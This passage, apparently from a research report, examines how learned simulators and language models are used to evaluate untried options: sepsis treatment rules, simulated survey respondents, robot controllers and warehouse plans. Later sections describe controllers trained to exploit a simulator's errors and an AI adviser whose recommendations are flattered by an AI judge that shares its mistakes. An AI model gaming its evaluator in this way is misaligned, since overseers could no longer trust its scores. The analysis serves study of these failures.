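Researchers have since planned two studies that would bring the system closer to clinical use, but published evidence does not show that it has affected anyone's treatment. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) describes a "passive evaluation" in which researchers would run the system on data from current British patients and show the output to off-duty doctors. In the second study, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, they would run it in real time beside patients in four intensive-care units. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* lists an observational study of 64 participants, due to finish in June 2023, but the entry was last updated in February 2023 and gives the study's status as "unknown". Imperial does not appear to have published results from either study, and neither was designed to test whether the advice saves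 lives.

Other experiments have examined how doctors react to such advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested 38 physicians in a mock intensive-care unit. Such experiments can show whether doctors would notice a dangerous recommendation, but not whether the ordinary recommendations are better than the doctors' own decisions. Randomised trials of AI in sepsis care are feasible. Clinical Trials Arena reports one with 66 physicians and 301 patients, though it tested whether feedback from a language model made physicians more likely to follow an established protocol and did not test a learned dosing rule.

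The claim that the AI Clinician outperforms doctors therefore has little more support than it had in 2018. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, finds that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective. It also reports that recent trials don't settle whether patients do better with more fluid early on or with less, so they don't clearly support the AI Clinician's preference for less. Researchers meanwhile keep producing new treatment rules in the same way. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed a rule for steroids from one database and validated it on another.

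*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* describes VASSPR, a trial now under way in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch at random between starting vasopressin early, at a low threshold, and starting it at a threshold four times as high. If starting early reduces deaths within 28 days, the trial will support OVISS's general advice to start the drug earlier. It will not test whether OVISS can pick the right moment for each patient, because all patients in a hospital have the same threshold at any one time.

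## Language models that simulate people's responses to a policy

The AI Clinician could recommend only doses that doctors had already given fairly often, because it learned from records of those doses. An analyst can describe any policy to a language model, including one that no government has tried, and ask how a particular person would respond. Researchers call the simulated people synthetic respondents or silicon samples. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers use them and what evidence could justify relying on them.

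Suppose a health ministry sent people a letter reminding them to get a flu vaccine, and now wants to know whether a £20 voucher would have worked better. An analyst writes a short profile, such as a 45-year-old woman who left school at 18, adds a description of the voucher offer, and asks the model whether she would get vaccinated. The analyst repeats this with thousands of profiles that together resemble the population, then runs them all again with the letter in place of the voucher:

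estimated effect = average simulated answer with the voucher − average simulated answer with the letter

If 62 per cent of the simulated people get vaccinated with the voucher and 40 per cent with the letter, the estimated effect is 22 percentage points.

Some researchers base each profile on a real person's interviews or earlier survey answers, and call the result a digital twin. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Park and co-authors interviewed 1,000 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If a woman repeated 80 per cent of her answers, a simulation of that quality would get about 68 per cent of her answers right.

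Unlike structural modeling, simulating responses with a language model doesn't require researchers to specify what people want or what constrains them. This saves a lot of work, but it leaves critics with no stated assumptions to dispute, so the method has to be judged by how its estimates compare with the results of real experiments.

### Seventy American survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and co-authors made such a comparison in a study that *Nature* published in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants, all from researchers who had registered their plans in advance. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, the design of each experiment and the answer scale. They also described invented participants to it, each with an age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook,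 according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz.

The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled predictions of human forecasters. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects in an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Steve Bickley, an economist at QUT in Australia, notes that combined forecasts from the model and humans were more accurate than either alone, which suggests that the two make partly different mistakes.

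However, GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size. Correlation doesn't measure this error. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is still 1. A ministry could use these predictions to choose the best message, but if it would only pay for a campaign that changed opinion by at least 5 points, it would fund the third message by mistake. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, as taz reports, so adding their predictions doesn't solve this.

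The experiments also measured what people said in a survey, which is usually a weaker test than measuring what they do. Some people who say a voucher would persuade them to get vaccinated will never visit the clinic. A model could predict the survey answers perfectly and still overestimate the number of vaccinations.

### Headline tests with the opposite bias

Researchers at Spotify tried a similar method on real behaviour. Their paper, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, uses records from the website Upworthy, which had run thousands of randomised tests of which headlines attracted more clicks. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to predict how often a typical reader would click on each headline. The raw predictions recovered only 39 per cent of the effect measured in human readers.

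The model's predictions were too large in the survey experiments and too small in the headline tests, so no single multiplier can correct both. The table starts from a true effect of 10 in each setting.

| | Survey experiments | Headline tests |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 10 | 10 |
| Raw simulated effect | 20 | 3.9 |
| Halved | 10 | 2 |
| Divided by 0.39 | 51 | 10 |

The two studies used different models, kinds of treatment and outcomes, and we can't tell which difference reversed the bias. An analyst with a new policy therefore doesn't know whether to shrink or enlarge the estimate.

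Spotify's researchers also tried to learn the correction from past headline tests. They fitted the relationship between predicted and real clicks on some tests and checked it on others. A straight-line fit missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors. More flexible methods, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, gave estimates within sampling error of the human result.

They also advise averaging several predictions for each headline, because a language model's output varies at random and this variation pulls the estimated effect towards zero. With a straight-line correction, the standard result for random error in a predictor is:

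share of the effect that remains = S ÷ (S + R/k)

Here S is the variance of the stable part of the predictions, R is the variance of the random part, and k is the number of predictions averaged. If S and R are equal, using one prediction per headline halves the estimated effect, while averaging nine preserves 90 per cent of it. Averaging can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Spotify points out that even an infinite number of predictions would give the effect on the language model rather than on users.

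### Field experiments and surprising results

Ashokkumar and co-authors also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large studies that try many treatments at once. The correlations were lower than for the survey experiments but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. According to taz, these studies included field experiments, which measure how people respond in ordinary life.

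Chen and co-authors used a language model to predict the findings of published field experiments in economics. *The AI interviewer* reports an accuracy of about 78 per cent over 276 experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* puts the number of experiments at 319 and describes the accuracy as highly uneven, with worse results for studies on gender or outside Western countries. The model chose between possible findings, so the 78 per cent doesn't measure how well it would have estimated the size of an effect.

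It is also hard to know whether 78 per cent is a good score. Suppose 75 out of 100 published experiments found what most people would have expected. A forecaster who always chose the expected finding would score 75 per cent but be wrong about every surprise, which is where a good adviser can improve most on common sense. If a ministry had rejected a popular policy because an adviser warned that it would fail, this forecaster would judge the warning to be a mistake.

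The available evidence suggests that language models tend to predict effects that aren't there. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Cui and co-authors, who simulated 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant among humans. Suppose both figures held for one model, and a ministry used it to test 100 policies, half of which worked. The model would predict an effect for about 40 of the 50 that worked and 41 of the 50 that didn't, so the ministry would learn almost nothing from a positive result. Positive results are probably more informative than this, because the two figures are maximums that may come from different models, and some of the effects that were not significant among humans may be real but small.

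Language models also have difficulty with interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of main effects in Cui and co-authors' replications but only 47 per cent of interactions. Governments often need to know about interactions. In the Mexican trial of school subsidies, for example, the effect was larger for girls than for boys, at least among landless families.

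Several studies that Hullman and colleagues review found that language models often follow economic theory more closely than people do, which is another reason for caution about surprising results. A language model that followed the standard theory of demand would have repeated its mistake about how the Mexican payments affected spending on food.

### Opinion polls without people

The largest errors appear in simulations of ordinary opinion polls. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to build digital twins of the members of an American survey panel. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the human ones by an average of 12 percentage points, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of them. In the simulation, 46 per cent of Americans approved of President Trump's performance, compared with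 34 per cent in the real survey.

A model can misestimate approval and still correctly estimate the effect of changing a policy. If it overestimates approval by 12 points under each of two policies, subtracting one estimate from the other removes the error. The poor polling results are therefore compatible with the good correlations in *Nature*. The difference between estimating opinions and estimating effects may also explain why Bickley reports that GPT-4's predicted effects were somewhat more accurate for Republicans, while Pew Research Center found larger errors in Republicans' simulated opinions than in Democrats'.

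Subtracting the simulated responses to one policy option from those to another helps only if the error is the same under both, but Pew Research Center found that errors in simulated survey results varied widely from question to question and between models. Its report, *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), repeats one survey of 6,700 people with OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

| Statement | Real adults (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.1 (%) |
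|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69 | 70 | 100 |
| Their side in politics has been losing more often than winning | 63 | 63 | 100 |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56 | 25 | 57 |

The average errors were similar, at 11.4 points for Claude and 13.3 for GPT. However, the two models did best on almost entirely different questions, and neither was reliably better on any topic, so an analyst couldn't have chosen the right model for a question in advance. GPT's unanimous answers can also hide a policy's effect, because if all simulated people are dissatisfied with the country under both policies, the estimated effect is zero whatever the policies really do.

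Running the simulation again doesn't reveal such errors. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a test in which Jahn and co-authors repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 simulated versions with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could reproduce their own earlier results surprisingly well without reproducing the human results equally well.

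### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using human data. Many researchers check a simulation against people in one setting and then trust it in a similar one, which offers no guarantee that its errors will be small there. The alternative, statistical calibration, uses real answers to the question that the analyst is trying to settle. In its simplest form:

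corrected average = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

This has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator in the sepsis example.

Suppose the ministry had first tried the voucher on 200 randomly chosen people and the letter on another 200. An analyst simulates those people and 10,000 others for each option.

| Share vaccinated | Voucher | Letter | Difference |
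|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated people | 62% | 40% | 22 points |
| 200 real people | 48% | 41% | 7 points |
| The same 200, simulated | 60% | 39% | 21 points |
| Real minus simulated | −12 points | +2 points | −14 points |
| Corrected estimate | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

The correction reduces the estimated effect from 22 points to 8. This is slightly higher than the 7 points from the real people alone because the model predicted that the 200 people offered the voucher would be a little less willing than the wider population. The corrected estimate is right on average however biased the model is, as long as the human sample is random, rather than 200 students, for example, and the analyst simulates everyone in the same way.

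Whether the simulation adds anything depends on how well it predicts individuals. The variance of the corrected estimate for the voucher is:

variance of simulated answers ÷ 10,000 + variance of (real − simulated) ÷ 200

With the 200 real answers alone, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If the simulation is wrong about 16 per cent of people, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, which would otherwise require about 330 real people. If it is wrong about 30 per cent, the standard error rises to 3.8 points, and the ministry would have done better to ignore the simulation. The average bias is −12 points in both cases. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several corrections of this kind improve precision, and provides software for dividing a budget between real participants and predictions.

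### Why an untried option has no such sample

In the original example, the ministry sent only the letter, so it has no real results for the voucher. An analyst therefore can't calculate the −12 points the correction requires.

Using the letter's gap to correct both simulated averages makes the estimate for the letter more accurate but doesn't change the estimated effect. Adding 2 points to each average gives 64 per cent for the voucher and 42 per cent for the letter. The difference is still 22 points, almost three times the corrected figure.

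Spotify states two conditions under which a correction learned from past experiments would carry over to a new one. The first, surrogacy, is that the model's prediction captures everything about the treatment that affects people's behaviour. It fails if the model predicts the same response to two letters but people trust one more because their own doctor signed it. The second, comparability, is that a given prediction corresponds to the same real behaviour in the new experiment as in the old ones. In the example, a simulated 60 per cent corresponds to a real 48 per cent with the voucher, which no one could have learned from the letter's results.

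Past experiments can reveal cases where these conditions failed, but they can't confirm that the conditions hold for a treatment nobody has received. Headlines were also close to an ideal case, because the treatments were short texts, the outcome was a click, and thousands of similar tests were available to learn from. A ministry may have only a handful of earlier campaigns, and a government deciding whether to leave a trading bloc has no earlier cases of its own.

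The ministry could run a trial of vouchers now. This is often the best available answer, but it measures how people respond this winter, when there may be more flu or more news coverage of it. Larger decisions can't be tested even this way, because nobody can give a random sample of British firms ten years of EU membership. A survey could ask their managers what they would have done, but they would be giving opinions about a hypothetical past, knowing what happened next.

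Companies update and withdraw their models, and even a good correction fitted to one version may be wrong for its replacement. The analyst therefore needs new human data from time to time.

### Hindsight contamination

A language model's training data include text written after most of the decisions an evaluator might want to judge. If an analyst asks a 2026 model how Swedes would have responded to a stay-at-home order in March 2020, the model has already been trained on the Swedish death figures, the experience of neighbouring countries and years of argument about who was right. This problem is called hindsight contamination. Pre-trained forecasters have a similar problem with California's cigarette sales, because they might have memorised the sales they were supposed to predict.

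A language model can't have memorised the outcome of an untaken option, but knowing the outcome of the chosen one can still distort the comparison. Suppose the vaccination model overestimates uptake by 12 points under both options, so the errors cancel when the options are compared, and the ministry has published the letter's result. If the model reproduces that result from its training data but still overestimates uptake under the other option, the estimated difference will be wrong by 12 points.

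| Share vaccinated | Voucher | Letter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Simulation without hindsight | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Simulation with the letter's result in its training data | 62% | 42% | 20 points |

The contaminated simulation matches the record perfectly, but its estimated effect is 2.5 times the true effect. An analyst who checked only its predictions for the letter would prefer it to the uncontaminated simulation.

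Opinions published after the decision can also affect the estimate for the untaken option. In the earlier example of two training schemes, the rejected scheme A would have found work for 3,000 more people than scheme B did. If newspapers later treated scheme B as a scandal and scheme A as the missed opportunity, a model trained on that coverage might estimate the difference at 6,000. The adviser who recommended scheme A would then get twice the credit they deserved because of journalists' opinions.

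The usual test for contamination compares a model's accuracy on results from before and after its training data end. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies that GPT-4 couldn't have seen, and 0.85 for all studies. The *Nature* version also reports that correlations remained high for studies not published or posted online by the cut-off date. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply recalling the results. The higher correlation for unpublished studies doesn't show that the model predicts better without hindsight, because those studies may have been easier to predict.

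The result also doesn't apply to famous decisions. A vast number of documents describe the consequences of Brexit or the Swedish pandemic policy, but few describe the outcome of a survey experiment. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers want to use simulated people to study past attitudes for which no human data exist, but nobody can check those simulations against real answers.

An analyst could instruct the model to answer as if it were still March 2020, but could not confirm that later information had no influence on its answers. A safer approach is to use a model trained only on text from before the decision. For a decision in 2016, the developer would have to give up a decade of later text and date every document correctly, including web pages edited since then.

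A model whose training data end too long before a decision also misses what people knew when they made their choices. This may have affected Pew's simulation, which put the share of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres at 3 per cent, when 25 per cent said in 2026 that they had. An evaluator therefore needs training data that end shortly before the decision, and would need a separate model for each decision.

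### Simulated users of a new assistant

Companies that build chat assistants can compare a new assistant with the current one before releasing it by having a language model play the customers. But all the records of real conversations come from the current assistant, so nobody knows how customers would respond to the new one.

Errors also have more chances to affect the result in a conversation than in a survey question, because each message affects the next. Suppose a simulated customer does something a real one wouldn't in 5 per cent of messages, and one such mistake sends the conversation off course. Over ten messages, 40 per cent of conversations go off course. If the new assistant asks unfamiliar questions and the error rate rises to 10 per cent, 65 per cent do. Now suppose that both assistants would solve 70 per cent of real customers' problems, and that conversations that go off course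 always fail. Despite being equally good, the current assistant would score 42 per cent in the simulation and the new one 24 per cent.

Training a language model to be a helpful assistant can make it worse at predicting people's responses. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on research by Binz and co-authors, who used records of about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. They compared base models, which have learned only to predict the next word of a text, with the assistants that developers had made from them. The base models predicted people's answers better in nearly every comparison, and in the Qwen family the gap grew with each generation even as the base models improved.

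The researchers suggest that the extra training makes models give friendlier or more correct answers than people do. A customer simulated by such a model might describe the problem clearly, follow every instruction and never lose patience. An assistant that fails with confused or angry customers would then score as well as one that can help them.

A test that scores each answer separately can't detect errors that build up over a conversation. Hullman and colleagues describe a stricter test, which Binz and co-authors had used earlier. The model continues from its own previous answers, and the researchers compare the whole sequence with sequences of human answers. For a new assistant, even this test requires some conversations with real customers.

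## Learned simulators that grade robot controllers and warehouse plans

An engineer can score a robot's control program in a learned simulator and then run the same program on the robot the same day. Robots and warehouses therefore offer a rare chance to compare a simulator's scores for untried options with what happens when someone tries them. Nobody can do this for a simulation of Britain had it stayed in the European Union. Roboticists call the program that chooses a robot's movements a policy, but this section calls it a controller to avoid confusion with government policy.

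### How a learned simulator scores a controller

A conventional simulator calculates motion from physical laws and needs a digital model of every object in the scene. A learned simulator is a neural network fitted to recordings of robots at work. With a camera-guided robot, scoring works like this:

1. An engineer supplies a real picture of the scene and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl".
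2. The controller receives both and outputs a movement.
3. From the picture and the movement, the simulator generates the pictures that the robot's cameras would show next.
4. The controller receives the generated pictures as if they were real and outputs another movement.
5. The last two steps repeat until time runs out, and a person or a second model scores the resulting video.

After the opening picture, the controller receives only predictions, so an error in one step carries over into the next. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured how errors build up in a simulator that predicts a four-legged robot's body and joint readings 50 times a second. Singh trained two versions on the same recordings, one to predict the next reading from the true previous ones and the other on chains of eight of its own predictions.

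| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Error of the one-step version, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds | 0.9 times |
| 24 | 0.48 seconds | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 2 seconds | 2 times |
| 368 | 7.4 seconds | 5 times |

An engineer who checked only the prediction for the next step would choose the wrong version. Even the better version misplaced the robot by 0.51 metres over two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured speed gave a smaller error of 0.45 metres.

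### Right order, wrong success rates

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show. The Google DeepMind team compared eight versions of a controller on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They moved the objects and reworded the instructions, sometimes with spelling mistakes or in Spanish, to make 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or failure. The team then ran the same combinations on real robots.

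The simulator ranked the controllers accurately by success rate, but the simulated rates were lower than the real ones. Contact with small objects is still hard to simulate, and in one video a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

The simulator therefore had good ranking accuracy (it put the options in the right order) but poor level accuracy (it got their results wrong). An evaluator may need one or the other, depending on the comparison. For example, if controller A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and controller B 60 per cent, a simulator that predicts 50 and 35 per cent ranks them correctly but underestimates both.

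| Comparison | Calculation | Estimated advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80 − 60 | +20 points |
| Both simulated | 50 − 35 | +15 points |
| A simulated, B observed | 50 − 60 | −10 points |

If a firm chose controller B, comparing B's real success rate with A's simulated rate makes A look worse, even though A is the better controller. Simulating both gives a much better answer, even though it means ignoring B's real result. But a correct ranking doesn't help a firm that requires a success rate of 75 per cent, because it would wrongly reject A based on its simulated rate.

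Choromanski and colleagues also used an image editor to add unfamiliar things to the opening pictures, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. The simulator correctly predicted that their best controller's success rate would fall least with soft toys nearby, more with a coloured cloth in the background, and most when it had to pick up an unfamiliar object. The correlation between simulated and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. Comparing controllers on unfamiliar objects was harder because all of them did badly.

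The team searched for dangerous behaviour in the same way. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors when told to close it. The real robot behaved as predicted when the team recreated these scenes with props. These tests confirm the hazards found in simulation but don't show how many were missed. To find out, the team would have to run the real robot in scenes where the simulated one had behaved safely.

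### What a correlation over eight controllers can show

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human scorers with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team took opening pictures from RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks controllers by their performance on real robots, and ran eight of the same controllers in a learned simulator for 30 seconds at a time. GPT-4o then scored the 4,186 resulting videos from 0 to 5.

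If a simulation error makes an object vanish from the video, a scorer who can record only success or failure will count that as the controller's failure. Jeon and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for progress made before the simulation broke down. They also told GPT-4o to judge progress only from the two fixed cameras. Most simulation errors appear in the wrist camera's view, so GPT-4o was to use that camera only to spot them. When they let it use the wrist camera to judge success as well, the rank correlation with RoboArena fell from 0.970 to 0.862.

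The ordinary correlation between simulated and real-world scores was 0.989. It was lower with a different judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and lower still when only complete successes counted.

| Scoring | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 5 | 0.989 | 0.944 |
| Complete successes only | 0.901 | 0.876 |

Each of these figures is uncertain because it is based on only eight controllers. If the eight were a random sample of all controllers, the standard approximation would give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.94 to 0.998 for the highest figure and 0.45 to 0.98 for the lowest. Running more simulations of the same eight makes their scores more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few controllers.

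A correlation also depends on how much the controllers' real success rates differ. Suppose eight controllers have real success rates of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 per cent, and the simulator's estimates are alternately five points too high and five points too low. The correlation is 0.98. If the real rates are instead 71, 72, 73 and so on up to 78 per cent, with the same errors, the correlation falls to 0.24 and the simulator scores the worst controller above the best. Engineers often need to choose between a controller and a slightly modified version of it. That choice is closer to the second case, as are many policy decisions.

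Jeon and colleagues then edited the opening pictures to show places such as a spacecraft, a nuclear facility and a mine tunnel. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena's. But RoboArena's scores come from tests in ordinary settings, so the result shows only that changing the scenery hardly altered the simulated ranking. It doesn't show whether that ranking would be right in the places pictured.

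Neither study trained its controllers inside the simulator that scored them. A simulator that ranks such controllers accurately may still be very inaccurate for a controller optimised to score highly in it.

### The robot that never fell in simulation

Singh tested this with the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Working mostly on a 2017 laptop, Singh rebuilt the model, fitted it to recordings its designers had released, and trained controllers inside three of the rebuilt simulators. Singh then tested whether the controllers could walk in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator. MuJoCo isn't a real robot, but the original designers' controller fell in only one of 80 episodes there, so it was possible for a controller to walk in it.

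The rebuilt simulators were accurate on recordings held out of training. Inside them, at most one of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In the physics simulation, the same three controllers fell in all 80 episodes, while a controller that Singh trained in the designers' original simulator fell in 10 per cent. Yet that controller scored 2.07 in its own simulator, and the other three scored 3.79 to 5.13 in theirs. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the rebuilt simulators lacked the original's penalty for uncertain predictions.

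This is model exploitation, in which an optimised decision rule scores well because of model errors that favour it. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because training keeps whatever changes raise the score, even when the gain comes from the simulator's mistakes. The failed controllers ended up in situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those the designers' controller encountered.

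The main mistake in this case came from the recordings, which contained 200 seconds of steady trotting and no falls. Part of the network predicts whether the robot has fallen. Always answering "no" is perfectly accurate on all 10,000 recorded moments, including any held out for testing, so a holdout check couldn't reveal the problem. When Singh gave the simulators the true readings from just before a fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12 per cent of cases.

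The same gap could affect a model of bank lending fitted only to years without a financial crisis. It might predict every held-out year well and still recommend lending rules that cause a crisis, because the data it was fitted to contain no crises.

### More data and better predictions did not help

The lack of falls in the training data wasn't the only cause of the error. Singh generated six million new training examples in MuJoCo, including some from controllers that often fell and some from random movements. One simulator trained on them predicted the physics more accurately than the designers' original at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead, but much less accurately at 368. This time the simulator overestimated falls. The designers' controller, which hardly ever fell in MuJoCo, fell in 39 per cent of episodes inside this simulator.

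A controller trained in another simulator built from the six million examples learned to end each episode almost immediately. The penalty for uncertain predictions was larger than the reward for walking, so every extra step lowered its score. Singh traced part of the failure to design mistakes in the new simulators, including too little training, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from more data.

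In a more controlled experiment, Singh started from the designers' simulator, which did produce walking controllers. He made 18 copies, adjusted each slightly using data from MuJoCo, and trained new controllers inside them. All 18 predicted the physics better than the original both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them, including the three with the lowest one-step error, produced controllers that failed to walk properly.

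Running the designers' controller inside each copy was a more useful check. Copies in which this trusted controller walked well tended to produce walking controllers, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The check may only have measured how far each copy had moved from the original, since all 18 came from the same simulator. It also requires a controller whose real performance is already known. An evaluator of public policy could likewise run a simulator under the existing policy. But a simulator can pass that test and still be wrong about the alternatives, as the model of sepsis patients was.

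The outcome measure also caused problems. In an earlier test of nine simulators, the two most heavily damaged by compression produced controllers that stood still and so never fell. These controllers ranked third and fourth of the nine in the physics simulation. Singh then introduced a measure of how well the robot followed its commands, and they scored almost zero on it.

The audit covers one robot with one gait and has one author. Even its best newly trained controllers were immature, falling in 31 to 45 per cent of episodes in the nine-simulator test. The figures may not apply elsewhere, but any model fitted to records without failures also has no examples of failure to learn from.

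### Training a simulator against its worst errors

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose dealing with exploitation while the simulator is being built. Developers usually choose the simulator with the smallest average prediction error. The proposal sets up a contest instead. One side looks for the controller whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap:

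choose the simulator that minimises [the largest value, over all controllers, of |real value − simulated value|]

The two aims can favour different simulators, as in this example with three controllers.

| | Real value | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 58 | 59 | 53 |
| Controller B | 55 | 54 | 50 |
| Controller C | 50 | 60 | 44 |
| Average error | | 4 | 5.3 |
| Largest error | | 10 | 6 |
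| Controller chosen | A | C | A |

Simulator 1 is more accurate on average, but its one large error makes the worst controller look best. Simulator 2 underestimates all three controllers but still ranks the best one highest, so the contest would favour it.

Checking every possible controller is impossible, so Dann and colleagues treat the search as an ordinary training problem. They reward a controller at each step according to an estimate of the simulator's error, so it learns to go where the predictions are worst. They then collect real data from those situations, refit the simulator and repeat. They prove that this process converges under their assumptions. In their experiments, it reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the situations that matter for choosing a controller, and controllers trained only in simulation performed close to the best possible. The experiments used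 a controlled two-dimensional scenario, much simpler than controlling a walking robot.

In policy evaluation, the real value in the formula is hard to obtain. A robotics team can let a robot fall over a few hundred times to find out where its simulator is wrong, but a government would have to adopt the policies its model was most wrong about, some of which would be harmful. It could still use the search to find the options on which several plausible models disagree most, and treat those options' scores with suspicion, but that would not reveal an error that all the models share.

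### Replaying outside events in a warehouse

Some future events don't need simulating, because the decision-maker's choices don't affect them. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to study capacity plans at a large retailer. An automatic rule orders stock for each product, and the warehouses can receive only so much each week. Planners can limit deliveries by adding an internal charge for each unit received, which makes the rule order less. They want to know how much stock would arrive under different charges, most of which will never be used.

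The simulator combines three kinds of information.

| Part of the simulation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Demand, prices, purchase costs and delivery times | Replayed from historical records |
| Sales and remaining stock | Calculated from arrivals and demand |
| Orders and arrivals | Simulated with learned components |

Suppose a warehouse has 100 units of a product and customers want 120 that week. If 50 more units arrive, it sells 120 and has 30 left. If a higher charge had reduced the delivery to 10, it would have sold 110 and been 10 short. The simulator can replay the demand of 120 in both cases, but it needs a record or estimate of what customers wanted, not just what they bought. If the small delivery was the real one and the simulator used the 110 sales as demand, it would miss the 10 extra sales that a larger delivery would have allowed.

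Replaying outside events is valid only if the orders don't affect them. Wang and colleagues could test this because the retailer had introduced one ordering rule for randomly chosen products. Prices and purchase costs showed no clear difference between products with and without the rule, but demand and delivery times differed slightly, so the assumption is approximately true. It would fail for many public decisions. For example, an epidemic model could replay the weather of March 2020 but not people's caution, which depends partly on how many others are dying, and therefore on the policy being tested.

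The study compared its estimates with two completed deployments. One lasted a year and covered about 20,000 products, and the other lasted three months and covered about 100,000 under a different rule. When the simulation replayed the real outside events and reset stock levels to their true values each week, its total for arriving goods was wrong by an average of 13.2 per cent in the longer deployment and 11.8 per cent in the shorter one.

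The simulator was less accurate for individual products. For every 100 units it ordered, the best-fitting estimate of the real order was about 70, and the simulated orders explained little of the variation in the real ones. Simulated sales matched real sales closely, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy because the simulator had been given the true demand. When Wang and colleagues put real orders and deliveries into the stock calculation, it reproduced real stock levels well, so they conclude that the errors came from the learned components. One possible reason is that the simulator leaves out practical constraints that change orders after the rule has made them.

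Planners can't replay demand that hasn't happened yet, so Wang and colleagues also trained a forecasting network on simulated runs with many different charges. They compared it with the same network trained on real records collected under earlier ordering rules. The table gives the average percentage error in forecasts of total arrivals.

| Deployment and training data | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
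|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year: simulated runs | 13.3 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| One year: earlier real records | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Three months: simulated runs | 12.7 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Three months: earlier real records | 25.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 25.2 |

Forecasts were more accurate when they used simulated data from the rule being deployed than when they used real data from a different rule. In the year-long deployment, the difference was small and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In the shorter deployment, the simulated data cut the error by roughly half or more, but the forecasts covered only three months. After the first four weeks, Wang and colleagues corrected the forecasts with a straight-line fit to the results so far. This reduced the three-week forecast error from 9.4 to 6.9 per cent in the shorter deployment, but made little or no difference at some other horizons.

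These comparisons test the forecasts only for the charges the retailer actually set, because nobody observed how much stock would have arrived under the alternatives. An average error of 12 per cent could easily exceed the difference between two reasonable plans. Comparing two simulated plans removes any error they share, but not a mistake about how strongly orders respond to the charge. The retailer could check for this by varying the charge at random between groups of products, as it had already done with the ordering rule.

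## When an AI adviser and its AI judge make the same mistakes

A robot controller trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. An AI adviser can benefit from an AI judge's errors in a similar way, even with no previous exposure to that judge, if both tend to overestimate the same options. Suppose a ministry asks one language model which of ten training schemes to adopt, rejects its recommendation, and later asks another model how the rejected scheme would have done. The adviser recommends the scheme it rates highest, which is often one it overestimates. If the judge overestimates that scheme too, the adviser's recommendation will be rated better than it should be.

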